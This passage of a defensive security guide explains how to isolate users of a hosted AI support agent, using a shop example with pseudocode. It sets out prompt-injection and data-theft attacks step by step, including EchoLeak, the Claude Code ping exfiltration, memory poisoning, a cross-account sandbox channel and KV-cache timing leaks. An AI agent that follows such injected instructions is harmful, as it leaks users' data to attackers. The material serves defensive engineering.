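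The set-up departed from OpenClaw's security advice, which says that the agents are not meant for several users and that untrusted people should not have direct access to channels such as Discord. The researchers also removed the software's default limits on tools. They wanted to find out whether such failures could occur, and they did not estimate failure rates or document every unsuccessful attack. The study therefore can't show how risky a properly configured OpenClaw agent is. It is more relevant to hosted agents, which are designed to deal with strangers.

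### The shop's two tools in pseudocode

The shop can't remove every argument from `get_order`, because a customer may have several orders. The model can supply the order number as long as the code supplies the owner:

```
get_order(order_number):
    customer = session.customer_id
    order = orders.find(number = order_number, owner = customer)
    if order is missing:
        return "order not found"
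    return order.contents, order.address, order.status
```

The search uses both the order number and the signed-in customer's ID, so a request for order 5513 finds nothing unless that customer placed it. The reply is the same for another customer's order as for an order number that doesn't exist, because a message such as "access denied" would confirm that the order was real.

A refund needs more conditions:

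```
issue_refund(order_number, reason):
    customer = session.customer_id
    lock this customer's account and today's total for unproven refunds
    order = orders.find(number = order_number, owner = customer)
    if order is missing or already refunded:
        refuse and stop
    if reason is "lost" and courier.status(order) is "lost"
            and order.total <= 200:
        approve
    else if reason is "damaged" and order.total <= 50
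            and customer has had no unproven refund this year
            and today's total + order.total <= 1000:
        approve, and add order.total to today's total
    else:
        send to staff and stop
    refund = save_refund(order)
    release the locks
    pay(order.original_card, order.total, refund.id)
```

The model no longer supplies an amount, and it never chose the card. It does supply the reason for the refund, and a user who controls the model can always claim damage, so the code caps refunds for damage. In its guidance for Agent Framework, Microsoft advises developers to check a model's arguments against a list of acceptable values. Here the only acceptable reasons are "lost" and "damaged".

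The locks prevent a customer from getting the same refund twice by requesting it in two chat windows. Without a lock, both requests could pass the check for an earlier refund before the system recorded either payment. *Provable Authority* (2026) proposes a similar step for agents that spend money. Its system reserves the amount against both a per-transaction limit and an overall limit in one indivisible operation, and only then issues a single-use credential.

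The refund's ID deals with a different kind of repetition. If the connection to the payment company fails, the harness may not know whether the payment went through. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), a survey of the field, warns that a retry can then repeat the operation. If the payment company ignores a second request with the same ID, the harness can safely try again.

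### Where the check can sit

The pseudocode puts the check in the tool's own code. The alternatives are rules in the database, a separate policy service, and tokens that carry the user's authority to another system.

The simplest place to check the user's permission is in each tool's code. Oso argues that only the application is close enough to the data to decide about individual records. But programmers have to write and maintain a separate check for every tool, and the protection fails if someone forgets one or adds a second route to the same data without a check. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls for complete mediation, an old security principle that every request must pass the check. This is hard to confirm when each tool has its own check.

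**Row-level rules.** Many databases can restrict which rows of a table a query may read or change. *Row Security Policies*, part of the manual for the PostgreSQL database, explains that an administrator writes a condition, such as "the order's customer number matches the current customer", and the database tests it on each row before returning anything. If row security is on and nobody has written a rule, the database returns no rows, so a new tool would still be safe if its programmer forgot the check.

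The main weakness is that some accounts are exempt. In PostgreSQL, superusers and roles with the BYPASSRLS attribute always bypass the rules. So does the table's owner, unless a setting forces the owner to obey them. A harness that connects with an administrator's account therefore gets no protection.

A 2025 demonstration by the firm General Analysis exploited this weakness in a developer's coding agent connected to a Supabase database. An attacker files a support ticket containing instructions to read a table of secret tokens and copy its contents into the ticket. When the developer asks the agent to show recent tickets, the agent reads the instructions and follows them. Willison (2025), in *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database*, points out that the agent connected through a role that bypasses all row-level rules. Supabase replied in *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) that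 the rules "remain fully enforced", though the connection may run at a higher privilege. Both accounts are accurate, because the rules were in force but the agent's role was exempt from them. Supabase also said that no customer had reported a leak of this kind.

By default, PostgreSQL allows access to a row if any applicable row-level rule does, so a broad rule added for a sales report could override a narrow one. Rules that read other tables can also fail when permissions change, because a query that is already running may wait for a record to be updated and then return the new version after checking the user's old permission. The manual recommends rules that use only values in the row, which would work for the shop's orders.

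The database also has to know who the customer is. The manual's examples compare each row with the name of a database user, but the shop won't want to create 40,000 database users. The harness could instead set a customer number for each query, but this would be unsafe if the model could write its own queries, because a query might change the number. Google Cloud's *Secure and control access to application data using parameterized secure views* describes a feature that lets all customers share one database role and filters the rows by customer, however the query is written. The application passes the customer's identifier separately from the query, so the model never handles it.

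A tool can check permissions through an **external policy service**, which is a separate program. The tool sends it a query, such as "may customer 17 read order 5512?", and goes ahead only if the answer is yes. One set of rules can then cover the website, the agent and the staff's own software. However, each check adds a network request, and the service needs up-to-date information on who owns what.

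Checking permission on every call gets slow when the data belongs to another company. Oso's *Authorization in LLM Applications* gives the example of a chatbot that finds 100 relevant passages in Notion, a note-taking service that accepts three requests a second. Checking each passage with Notion would take more than 30 seconds. The operator could copy Notion's permissions in advance, but someone who lost access this morning might still have it in the copy. If a policy service stops working, the tools have to refuse every request, since allowing them all would give an attacker a reason to crash the service. The service also doesn't protect tools that never query it.

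**Delegated tokens.** The shop's broker already issues a simple token of this kind, for reading one customer's orders. Tokens are more useful when the other system belongs to someone else. Suppose the shop's courier lets customers redirect parcels through their own courier accounts, and a customer wants the agent to do it. The standard RFC 8693, an extension of OAuth, covers this:

1. The customer signs in with the courier and consents, and the courier's authorisation server issues a token for the customer.
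2. The harness sends that token to the authorisation server together with the shop's own credential.
3. The server returns a new token that names the customer as the person concerned and the shop's agent as the party acting for them.
4. The harness sends the new token with the request to redirect the parcel. The courier checks the token, and also checks that the parcel is this customer's.

A cruder method is to reuse the customer's own token, but the courier's records would then attribute the agent's actions to the customer. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) recommends tokens with both names because they leave an auditable link between the user and the agent. *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (2026) explains that other OAuth extensions can limit a token to one service and add structured details of what it permits. The paper focuses on a remaining gap, which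 is that a permitted call may return something new, such as access to another account, that nobody anticipated when granting permission.

Step 4 still needs an ordinary permission check. OAuth describes permissions as scopes, which are usually broad categories such as "redirect parcels". *Overlaying Governance* (2026) notes that scopes limit what an application may do for a user but don't define what the user may do. If the courier checked only the scope, the agent could use a valid token to redirect a stranger's parcel.

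Permission checks are harder when agents form a chain. If the shop's agent hands part of a task to a courier's agent, each handover needs a new token, and *HDP* (2026) points out that the authorisation server has to be reachable every time. *AIP* (2026) adds that an agent can't narrow a token's permissions before passing it on, because only the server can do that. *AIP* also says that the new token has no record of the original chain, but *HDP* says that RFC 8693 lets a token list earlier parties. *AI Identity* (2026) claims only that no widely used format carries a chain that the recipient can verify cryptographically, which is easier to accept. *AIP* and *HDP* each propose their own format.

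Tokens can also keep working after the permission behind them ends. In Beede's test, an agent still had access to GitHub after the user had explicitly disconnected it.

| Where the check sits | Main cost | How it fails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tool code | Programmers repeat it in every tool | One tool or route lacks the check |
| Row-level rules | The database must know the end user | An administrator role, or a rule that is too broad |
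| External policy service | A delay on each call, and data to keep current | Stale data, an outage, or a tool that never asks |
| Delegated token | An authorisation server and user consent | Scopes too broad for single records, or access that outlasts consent |

For the shop, the best choice is a check in each tool, with a row-level rule behind it and a database role that can't bypass the rule. A programmer would then have to make two mistakes to expose a stranger's order. A policy service would be excessive for five tools with one simple ownership rule. It makes more sense for a company with many applications and complicated rules about staff.

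### When the agent needs more authority than its user

Some agents have to do things that their users can't do alone, such as issuing refunds or recovering accounts. Account recovery is the harder case because people who have lost their password have no session to check. *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked* (Whittaker, 2026) reports that Meta gave this job to an AI assistant, which sent reset links for other people's accounts to attackers' own email addresses when they asked. The attackers could then take over any account that lacked two-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides the password).

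According to Meta's notice to the Office of the Maine Attorney General, the breach affected 20,225 people, began on 17 April 2026 and went undiscovered until 31 May. Meta said that the tool worked as intended, but that "a bug in a separate code path" skipped the check that the email address belonged to the account. If so, the attackers did not need to manipulate the model. The agent's extra authority would have been fairly safe if code had sent every link to the address on file, regardless of what anyone typed.

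The shop can't reduce every refund to such a clear rule. Three controls can help, and each of them misses something.

**Fixed limits** cap losses but don't prevent fraud. Under the limits in the pseudocode, someone with 20 accounts could claim $50 on each and use up the day's $1,000. If this continued unnoticed with new accounts every day for a year, the shop would lose $365,000, so someone has to investigate when the daily limit is reached. Limits are less useful when each loss is serious. The Instagram breach averaged about 450 accounts a day, which might not stand out among the password resets on a service of that size.

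**Separate approval** means someone other than the customer must agree. Microsoft suggests requiring approval for tools that change data, handle sensitive information, can't be undone or affect many people at once. In its framework, tools run without approval unless the developer requires it. At the shop, an employee would approve any refund outside the automatic rules. The employee's screen should show the order and the courier's record. Code should fetch both, because a summary by the model may repeat whatever the customer told it.

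The approval also has to be a database entry for one order and one amount. If it is only a sentence in the conversation, a customer can type the same sentence. Zhou and Zhang describe SUDP, a system that ties each approval to a standard description of the operation, which a separate program then carries out. They also warn that approvals can become outdated. Suppose an employee approves a $300 refund for a lost parcel on Monday and the payment is due on Wednesday. If the parcel turns up on Tuesday, the code should stop the payment, so it has to check the courier's record again just before paying.

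A person can still approve the wrong thing. Supabase warns that people will tire of approving every tool call, and a convincing lie about a broken vase may fool an employee as well as a model. Approval also covers only the actions its designers thought of. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes an attack on Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code, which asked for approval before running many commands that could send data out. The developers had exempted `ping`, which tests whether another computer is reachable. Instructions hidden in a file got the agent to run `ping` with secrets in the other computer's name, and looking up that name sent the secrets to the attacker.

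**Asking the customer to confirm an action** catches the agent's mistakes, but it doesn't stop a customer who is lying. It also fails when a thief has taken over the account, because the thief can confirm the action too. This matters little for a refund to the original card, since the money goes back to the real customer. Changing the delivery address is riskier, so the shop could send a code to the phone number already on file and have the harness check it before making the change.

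## Separating one user's stored data from another's

The permission checks in `get_order` and `issue_refund` run only when the model calls those tools, but the harness also adds text to the context on its own. It loads the conversation so far and the customer's saved notes, and in many products it also searches a document index or reuses an earlier answer. If it loads another customer's text by mistake, the model may repeat it in an ordinary reply, and no check inside a tool will catch it. The shop therefore has to examine each data store for ways one customer's data could get into another's conversation.

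### Conversation history

A harness usually saves each conversation under a session identifier, so that a customer can reload the page and carry on. If the server returns a conversation to anyone who supplies its identifier, one user can read another's. An attacker might find an identifier in a shared link or a browser's history, or guess it if the shop numbers its conversations in sequence. In its security guidance for AG-UI, a protocol that connects apps and web pages to agents, Microsoft advises developers to generate session identifiers on the server from secure random values and to verify who owns a session before processing a request. The ownership check is still needed when identifiers are random, because they can be exposed, as in Casco's case of the identifier in a video.

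One user's history can also leak to another without an attack. In March 2023, some ChatGPT users saw the titles of strangers' conversations. OpenAI's *March 20 ChatGPT outage* traces this to Redis, a fast temporary store that the company used to avoid querying its database for every request. Many requests shared a pool of connections to Redis. Each request put its query in one queue and took the response from another. If the server cancelled a request between those two steps, the response stayed in the queue, and the next request on that connection received it. This usually caused an error, but if the leftover response matched the expected data type, the server treated it as valid. At 1 a.m. on 20 March, OpenAI made a change to its server that caused a spike in cancellations.

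Besides the titles, users may have seen the first message of another user's new conversation. The bug may also have exposed payment details of 1.2% of the ChatGPT Plus subscribers who were active in a nine-hour window. The details included names, email and payment addresses, and the type, expiry date and last four digits of credit cards. OpenAI believed that very few people's details had reached someone else. It patched the bug and added a check that data from the cache matches the user requesting it.

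The model had no part in this leak, so better training would not have prevented it. The shop could make a similar mistake by putting a cache in front of its order database. A row-level rule would protect the first read of an order but not later reads from the cache. Each cached record should include its owner's account number, and the code should check that number against the session's on every read from the cache.

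A flaw made public in October 2026 was also an ordinary web fault. *How We Took Over ChatGPT Accounts* (Willison, 2026) summarises how the firm Parameter Labs created a ChatGPT share link that could steal private data from any signed-in user who opened it. ChatGPT displays small web apps in a sandboxed frame, but code inside the frame could insert HTML into the surrounding page, which let an attacker run code with the visitor's login. OpenAI fixed the flaw and paid a $5,000 reward. Stricter separation of stored conversations would not have prevented this, because the requests came from the victim's own browser.

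### State that the browser holds

Some harnesses store nothing between messages and have the browser send the whole conversation back each time, so the user can alter it. Microsoft warns that a malicious client can add system messages, invent earlier replies by the agent, or fake the record of a tool call. AG-UI also lets the client supply tool descriptions and other data, any of which can contain instructions. A customer of the shop could insert a fake tool result showing that the courier lost order 5512. The `issue_refund` code in the previous section would ignore this because it queries the courier directly, but the agent might still promise a refund.

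Microsoft recommends putting a trusted server between the browser and the agent. The server accepts only the user's text and a few simple preferences, labels the text as a user message, and builds the rest of the agent's input itself. The shop's harness can do this easily because it already runs on the shop's server.

If state has to pass through the browser, the server can sign it by using a secret key to compute a code from the state, the account and the session. If the state is later changed, the code no longer matches. A user can still send back an old state with its valid signature. For example, a customer who has received a refund could replay the signed state from before the refund. To prevent this, the server has to store at least which turn came last.

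Encrypting data doesn't by itself tie it to one user. Some AI companies return a model's reasoning to the client as an encrypted block, which the client sends back on the next turn so the model can continue from it. The client can't read the block, but may be able to submit it in a different account or session. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) proposes several repairs. The easiest is to include the user's identifier in the data that the encryption authenticates, so that a block from one account is rejected in another. The paper also suggests linking each block to its session and to the block before it, and never accepting the same block twice. A user who branches off from an earlier point in a conversation would get a new chain from that point.

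The first repair would not separate the shop's customers from one another. All 40,000 reach the AI company through the shop's single account, so every customer's blocks would carry the same identifier. The shop should store any such blocks in its harness, under the customer's session, and never send them to the browser.

### Reading other users' memories

An agent's long-term memory can leak through ordinary conversation if users share it. *Unveiling Privacy Risks in LLM Agent Memory* (2025) tested this on two agents that saved past requests and their solutions to use as examples for new requests. One agent wrote code to query hospital records, and the other shopped online. Both ran on GPT-4o, and each had 200 saved requests.

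When a request *q* arrives, such an agent scores every saved request *qᵢ* for similarity, *f*(*q*, *qᵢ*), and copies the *k* highest-scoring records into the context. The score doesn't depend on who wrote the records, so an attacker only has to send a request that retrieves other people's records and gets the model to output them.

Each attack prompt combined a request for the saved examples with an instruction to output them in a form the agent could produce. The request specified the examples because a general request to repeat the context mostly returned other material. The shopping agent, for instance, didn't write replies, so the instruction was to type the examples into the shop's search box. GPT-4 generated 30 such prompts for each agent, given only the kind of task the agent did.

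The prompts extracted 50 of the 200 saved requests from the hospital agent and 26 from the shopping agent. The hospital agent retrieved four saved requests for each prompt, so 30 prompts could have revealed at most 120 different ones, and the attack extracted 42% of that maximum. Without the second part of the prompt, the shopping agent revealed only 6 requests.

The paper also tested different memory sizes and concluded that larger memories are riskier. Using the same number of prompts against the hospital agent, the attacker extracted 31 requests from a memory of 50 and 59 from a memory of 500. The share extracted fell from 62% to 12%, so any one person's record was less likely to leak. That offers little reassurance, because the number of extracted requests kept rising as the attacker sent more prompts.

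The model used in the experiment is now old, and newer ones may refuse more of these prompts. But the paper's limitations section identifies a more reliable defence. The agents stored all users' records together, and separating them by user would limit what an attacker can reach. If the harness searches only the signed-in customer's records, the same 30 prompts return the attacker's own requests.

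Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) report in *Isolated but Exposed* that OpenAI, Anthropic and the memory company Mem0 all tie each user's memory to a unique identifier. They accept that this completely stops other users from extracting the memory, but show that a malicious tool still can. The attacker publishes a useful tool, such as a weather service, and waits for agents to call it. The agents studied also use the text of a tool's reply to search the user's memory. The attacker can therefore choose which memories enter the context, and can add an instruction to send them to the tool in the next call.

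A simple version of this attack worked poorly because every reply contained the same instruction, so the searches resembled one another and kept finding the same records. Gao and colleagues avoided this by giving the instruction once, which stayed in the conversation, and putting only new topic words in later replies. Agent software usually stops after 5 to 20 tool calls per request, so the attack also saved an instruction to resume later. On agents using GPT-5-mini, it extracted 80.0% of the records when the attacker had unlimited opportunities and 47.0% when users triggered the malicious tool only 20 times.

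The shop wrote its own tools, so it is less exposed than an operator that installs strangers' tools. It can reduce its exposure further if the harness selects notes only by account, so that text on a courier's page can't affect what gets loaded. Each tool should also accept only the fields it needs, so that there is no argument that could hold a customer's notes.

### Planting false memories

An attacker can also write to a shared memory through ordinary conversation. *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (2025) describes an attack on a medical agent that makes it fetch one patient's prescription when a user asks about another:

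1. The attacker asks an ordinary question about patient A and adds text that leads the agent to reason that it should look up patient B.
2. The harness saves the question and the agent's reasoning as an example for later.
3. The attacker repeats the question with less and less added text, until the saved example is a plain question followed by false reasoning.
4. Another user asks about patient A. The agent retrieves the false example, copies its reasoning and looks up patient B.

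The attacker never touches the database or the victim's messages. The attack does, however, assume that all users share one memory.

It also works less well if the memory already contains correct examples. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) started with six correct memories about the victim and varied how many memories the agent retrieved for each question:

| Memories retrieved | Successful attacks, GPT-4o-mini | Successful attacks, Llama-3.1-8B |
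| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 6% | 0% |
| 5 | 20% | 13% |
| 10 | 38% | 27% |

With Llama and three retrieved memories, 99% of the attempts to plant a false record succeeded, but none of them changed the agent's later behaviour. The paper argues that real healthcare systems would be safer still because they hold millions of records. This is only partly convincing, because an agent retrieves the records most similar to the question. Many correct records about patient A would dilute a false one about that patient, but a million records about other patients would hardly do so.

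It is also unclear how well these attacks would work if anyone checked what goes into memory. *MAFIA* (2026) points out that earlier studies of query-only attacks used explicit malicious text and small memories that nobody audited.

Some products share memory between users on purpose. *MemPoison* (2026) discusses workspace agents in which any member's messages, or those from a stolen account, can affect the agent's answers to everyone else. Medical assistants that write records for several clinicians are starting to work this way. The attack in the paper is hard to notice because the planted memory is meant to come up only when a question contains a particular trigger. A team that wants shared memory has to accept some of this risk, but it can at least record who wrote each entry and let only certain members add entries that affect everyone.

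Giving each user a separate memory stops other users from writing to it, but a hostile web page or email can still plant the lasting false information that the Frontier Model Forum warns about. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) describes an attack in which the agent retrieves a planted memory when the user asks it to send an email, and may add the attacker's address to the recipients. *MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark for this kind of attack, puts malicious text in a single tool result, lets ordinary tasks continue without further interference, and checks whether a later session carries out the attacker's aim. An operator that tests only one session at a time would miss attacks that take effect in a later one.

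### Document indexes

A document index works much like the memories above. The harness splits documents into passages, represents each as a vector, and copies the passages closest to the user's question into the context. Gao and colleagues describe the usual attack as an anchor, which is a topic such as "diabetes" that steers the search, plus a command for the model to repeat the retrieved passages. Attackers have picked topics at random, had a model suggest them, or used each stolen passage to guess what comes next in the document.

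If some users aren't allowed to read every document, the harness has to apply their permissions before the search ranks anything. Suppose the index instead returns the five closest passages and the harness then removes those the user isn't allowed to see. If all five belong to someone else, the user gets nothing, even though the sixth-closest passage may have been one they could read. The user can also infer from the empty result that the index has something on the topic.

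The shop's `search_articles` needs no filter as long as its index contains only published help articles. If someone later added old customer emails to the index to improve the agent's answers, customers could read each other's emails, and anyone who had written to the shop could plant text for the agent to find.

### Uploaded files and sandboxes

Customers might send the shop photographs of damaged goods. Like conversations, one customer's files can reach another if the server returns a file to anyone who has its address. Files can also remain in a sandbox that the operator reuses, as on the platform that Eykholt and colleagues tested. The simplest remedy is to create a new sandbox for each session and destroy it and its storage afterwards.

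A new sandbox can still leak data if it can reach anything outside. Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (March 2026) reported that ChatGPT's supposedly isolated environment for running code had a hidden route to the public internet. A single malicious prompt could send the user's messages and uploaded files through that route.

The same company found a route between accounts later in the year and published Alexey Bukhteyev's report on it, *The Shared Clipboard Inside the Sandbox*, on 8 September 2026. Containers belonging to different ChatGPT accounts couldn't contact one another, but all of them could install software through the same internal package service. A container could use that service to attach labels to a package, and any other container could read them. According to the report, as quoted in TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers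 read Gmail messages*, the labels "effectively became a shared clipboard".

An attack used the labels like this:

1. The attacker leaves instructions in a label from their own account.
2. The victim pastes in a prompt from the attacker, or opens a shared conversation, that tells the agent to check the label during its next reply.
3. The victim's agent reads the instructions and follows them with the victim's permissions.
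4. The agent writes the results to a label, and the attacker's container collects them.

The attack could expose the conversation, its files and the contents of connected apps. In Check Point's demonstration, ChatGPT retrieved email data from the victim's Gmail account and sent it to the attacker's session within one turn. According to medianet's *Sicherheitslücke in ChatGPT entdeckt* (2026), the victim saw the normal answer, and the only sign of the attack was a caption beside it that appeared after the agent had read the data. OpenAI confirmed that it had shut down that package service.

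The 2023 bug showed users small pieces of random strangers' data without any attack. Exploiting the 2026 flaw required an attacker to reach a particular victim, but the attacker could then choose what to take. The attack combined an ordinary platform fault, the shared labels, with a prompt injection that made the victim's agent use them. An operator's inventory should therefore include every service that its sandboxes share, and note whether one sandbox can write anything that another can read. Package services, logs and temporary storage are easy to forget.

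### Cached answers

To save money, an operator may store the agent's answers and reuse them when another user asks a similar question. This can leak data even without an attack. For example, one customer asks "Where is my parcel?" and the agent replies that it is on its way to 14 Mill Lane. If the harness saves that reply and reuses it when another customer asks the same question, the second customer gets the first customer's address. An attacker would only need to keep asking common questions until a reply contained another user's data.

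The harness can prevent this because it can check what was in the context. At the shop, it could cache an answer only if the context contained just the system prompt, one question and some help articles, with no saved notes or `get_order` results. The question may still contain personal details, so the shop could also limit caching to a fixed list of common questions.

Excluding earlier messages also prevents customers from poisoning the cache this way: a customer could otherwise spend several turns persuading the agent that the shop accepts returns for two years, then ask about returns and leave the false answer in the cache for everyone.

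### The model server's cache of processed prompts

A model must process the whole context before producing the first token of a reply. The server can keep the intermediate results, known as the key-value (KV) cache, and reuse them for later prompts that start with the same text. This saves a lot of computation at the shop, where every prompt starts with the same system prompt and tool descriptions.

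Reusing cached results also makes the reply start sooner, which can expose other users' prompts. An attacker guesses how someone else's prompt begins, sends the guess, and times the response. A fast response suggests that another user recently sent the same text. By trying different continuations and keeping the fastest, the attacker can recover the prompt piece by piece. *Governing the KV Cache* (2026) cites three independent attacks, PromptPeek, EarlyBird and InputSnatch, that reconstructed victims' prompts with a 100% success rate. It attributes all three to servers looking up cached results by the text alone, regardless of whose request produced them.

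These attacks are harder on a busy server. Abu Bakar (2026), in *Characterizing Contention-Induced Reliability Collapse in KV-Cache Timing Side Channels*, measured the timing signal on live servers under different loads. On the main server, which ran an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, the signal was strongest with no other traffic, at a Cohen's *d* of 0.78. (Cohen's *d* is the difference between the average times for cached and uncached text, divided by the typical spread of the times.) With two simulated users, *d* fell to 0.21, and adding more users did not detectably change it.

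An attacker can partly make up for a weak signal by averaging more measurements. The number needed grows with 1/*d*², so this drop would require about 14 times as many. Repeating a guess is difficult because the first attempt caches the text, so the next one is fast whatever the victim sent. Measurements on quiet servers therefore overstate the danger, but the signal doesn't disappear under load.

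The most direct defence is to give each user a separate section of the cache. *Mirage* (2026) notes that this ends the timing leak between users but loses the efficiency of reusing shared text. It proposes keeping the shared cache and disguising the timing only when a pattern of requests looks like probing, a defence that depends on recognising the attack. *Governing the KV Cache* instead includes the authenticated user in the cache's lookup key, so an attacker's guess can never match a victim's entry. It also describes a variant that allows some reuse between users.

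The shop rents its model, so it can't change the cache. Even a provider that separates its customers' caches will probably treat the shop as one customer, so the shop's 40,000 customers would share a section of the cache. But the shop can get much the same separation by having its harness insert a random string, different for each account, right after the system prompt and tool descriptions. These caches match text from the start of the prompt, so the system prompt and tool descriptions can still be cached for everyone, but two customers' prompts never match beyond them. The string adds only a few tokens per message, so the shop doesn't need to estimate how likely the attack is before using it.

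### Models trained on customers' conversations

An operator may also fine-tune a model, which means training it further on the operator's own examples, such as past support conversations. Models sometimes memorise parts of their training text, particularly text that appears many times. If the shop fine-tuned one model on all its customers' conversations, an attacker could type the start of a likely sentence, such as "Please deliver it to Ms", and see how the model completes it. Some completions might contain real customers' details, though the attacker can't be sure which.

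Fine-tuning mixes everyone's data into one set of parameters, so there are no separate records for a filter to select. Deleting one customer's data may require retraining the model. An operator with a few large tenants can train separate add-on parameters for each and load only the ones for the tenant being served. Removing names and addresses before training also helps, though automatic removal misses some. Some training methods limit how much any one example can affect the model, but they usually reduce its quality somewhat.

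The shop has little reason to take this risk. If it wants the agent to sound a certain way, it can fine-tune on invented conversations. It can keep facts about customers in the database, where `get_order` can check who is asking.

### Separate stores or one filtered store

An operator can either give each tenant a separate store for memory, files and document indexes, or keep everyone's data in one store and filter it by tenant. The shared store is cheaper to run because there is only one to back up, upgrade and search, but any query that omits the filter can return everyone's data.

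When each customer's data is in a separate store, a query with a missing condition can't expose anything outside the store that the code has opened. The operator can also encrypt each store with its own key, and delete a departing customer's data by deleting the store. Separate stores reduce the number of places where a mistake can expose data, but they don't provide complete isolation, because some code still has to choose which store to open. If that code relies on the model's output, or on a variable left over from the last request, it can open the wrong store and give one customer all of another's data.

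The better choice depends mostly on how many tenants there are and how much a leak would harm each one. A company that sells an agent to 50 hospitals should probably give each a separate store, since one leak could expose thousands of patients and maintaining 50 stores is manageable. It would still need filters for individual staff within each hospital's store.

The shop has 40,000 tenants with a few short notes each, so separate databases would be far more trouble than they are worth. It can keep the notes in one table with the same row-level rule as its orders. It also doesn't need a similarity search, because the harness can load all of one customer's notes every time. The shop can then make the notes themselves less dangerous:

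```
save_note(field, value):
    customer = session.customer_id
    if field is "language" and value is a language the shop supports:
        save it for this customer
    else if field is "delivery address"
            and value is the number of an address in this account:
        save it for this customer
    else:
        refuse and stop
```

Free-text notes would let the agent remember more, such as that a customer dislikes phone calls, but a hostile web page could also get its instructions saved in them. If the agent can store only the customer's language and a choice among addresses the customer has already added, the worst a page can do is change those settings. The harness can also show the address for confirmation before each order.

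These measures separate accounts, but two people may share an account. If a couple used the same login before they broke up, either of them can still ask the agent where the other's parcels are going. The shop can help by making it easy to sign out every device and by requiring a code sent to the account holder's phone before the agent reveals a newly added address.

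## Limiting what the agent's answers are trusted for

An agent that has read only the right customer's data can still do harm through its answer. Software may treat an unsafe answer as safe, or a person or program may accept a false answer as true. These errors need different remedies because an answer can have one problem without the other. For example, "Your refund of $86 has been paid" is safe for a browser to display but may be false, while a reply with correct order details may contain code that runs in the browser of whoever opens it.

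### How text becomes an instruction

OWASP's *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling* gives much the same advice as Goedecke, to treat a model's output like a user's input, and applies it to every program that receives the output.

The danger comes from characters that the receiving program treats as commands. In a web page, angle brackets mark HTML tags, which can make the browser show a picture or run a script. If the shop's website copies the agent's reply straight into the page and the reply contains a script, the browser may run it. In this attack, called cross-site scripting, an attacker's code runs in another person's browser as part of a site that person trusts. The code can read the page and send requests with that person's login.

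Answers can cause trouble in other places too:

- A link can carry data. If the model writes a customer's phone number into a link, anyone who clicks it sends the number to the owner of the linked site.
- An image can carry data in the same way but needs no click, because the browser requests it as soon as it displays the reply.
- A tool that pastes an answer into a database query is open to SQL injection.
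- A shell treats a semicolon as the end of one command and the start of another. A tool that pastes a file name from the model into a command line may therefore run a second command.
- In a file path, two dots mean the folder above. A tool for saving customers' photographs in one folder might overwrite a file in another.

### Script in the support staff's browsers

Cybernews' *Lenovo “Lena” AI Chatbot Exploited via XSS Prompt Injection* (2025) describes an attack on Lenovo's support chatbot, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4. Cybernews researchers sent the chatbot a single message of about 400 characters, containing an ordinary question about a laptop and a request for the answer in HTML with an image at the end. The image's address did not exist, and when the image failed to load, the HTML would make the browser send its cookies to a server the researchers controlled.

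The chatbot wrote the HTML, and Lenovo's server saved it in the conversation history. The researchers then asked for a human. When a support employee opened the conversation, their browser ran the code and sent their session cookies. Someone with those cookies could have signed in to the support system as the employee, without a password, and perhaps read other customers' chats.

Lenovo confirmed the cross-site scripting flaw and fixed it. Cybernews also suggests that an attacker might have been able to run commands on Lenovo's computers and install a back door. Its researchers didn't try this, and code in a browser page normally can't do either without a further flaw.

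The shop is exposed in the same way, because it sends refunds outside its automatic rules to staff. A customer who runs a script in their own browser gains little, since they already control that browser. But if the script runs on an employee's approval screen, it can approve the customer's refund. Browsers let a site hide its session cookie from scripts, which would keep the script from stealing the cookie, but the script could still press the approval button while the employee is signed in.

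### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that answers employees' questions from their emails, files and chats. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, explains how researchers at Aim Labs could steal data from it by sending someone an email:

1. The attacker's email contains instructions that seem to address the human recipient. Microsoft's filter for prompt injection doesn't recognise them.
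2. The employee later asks Copilot about something at work. Copilot searches for relevant material and retrieves the email, which covers several common topics to make this more likely.
3. Following the email's instructions, Copilot adds an image to its answer and puts the most sensitive information in its context into the image's address.
4. The employee's browser requests the image, and the information reaches the attacker's server.

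Microsoft had two defences against the last two steps. Copilot removed outside links from its answers, but its filter recognised only the usual way of writing them. Markdown, the notation Copilot used to format its answers, has several other ways to write a link or image. The web page also had a content security policy, a list of the sites the browser may load the page's content from. The attacker's site wasn't on the list, but a Microsoft Teams service was, and that service would fetch any address on request.

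Aim Labs reported the flaw in January 2025. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) says that Microsoft deployed a fix on its servers in May and disclosed the flaw on 11 June. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that Microsoft rated its severity 9.3 out of 10 and the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5. Microsoft knew of no attack on a customer.

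EchoLeak was only partly a first. Willison, in a June 2025 post on *Breaking down 'EchoLeak'*, calls it an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products. *Trust No AI* (2024) records an earlier flaw in Copilot itself, which put data from the user's inbox into a link. The user was then prompted to click the link, a step that Aim Labs eliminated with EchoLeak.

Ravia recommends the guardrails that Aim Labs developed, which examine what the model is doing with untrusted text. A simpler measure would have stopped this attack at its last step. If the page had not displayed images from the model's answers, the browser would have sent nothing automatically, even if the email had completely fooled Copilot. Removing clickable links to outside sites would also have stopped the version that needed a click.

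Browser controls don't cover requests that the agent sends from a server. *Compositional Threat Analysis* describes ShadowLeak, a flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research tool that OpenAI fixed in August 2025. Hidden instructions in an email could make the tool collect data from the user's inbox and open a web address containing that data. The request came from the service's servers. An operator therefore has to limit requests from both the browser and the server, which at the shop means limiting both the chat page and `fetch_page`.

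### Controls that match the destination

The basic control is encoding, which converts characters with a special meaning into a form that the destination treats as plain text. In HTML, for instance, `<` becomes `&lt;`, so the browser displays an angle bracket instead of starting a tag. The encoding has to suit the destination, since HTML encoding doesn't make text safe in a shell command.

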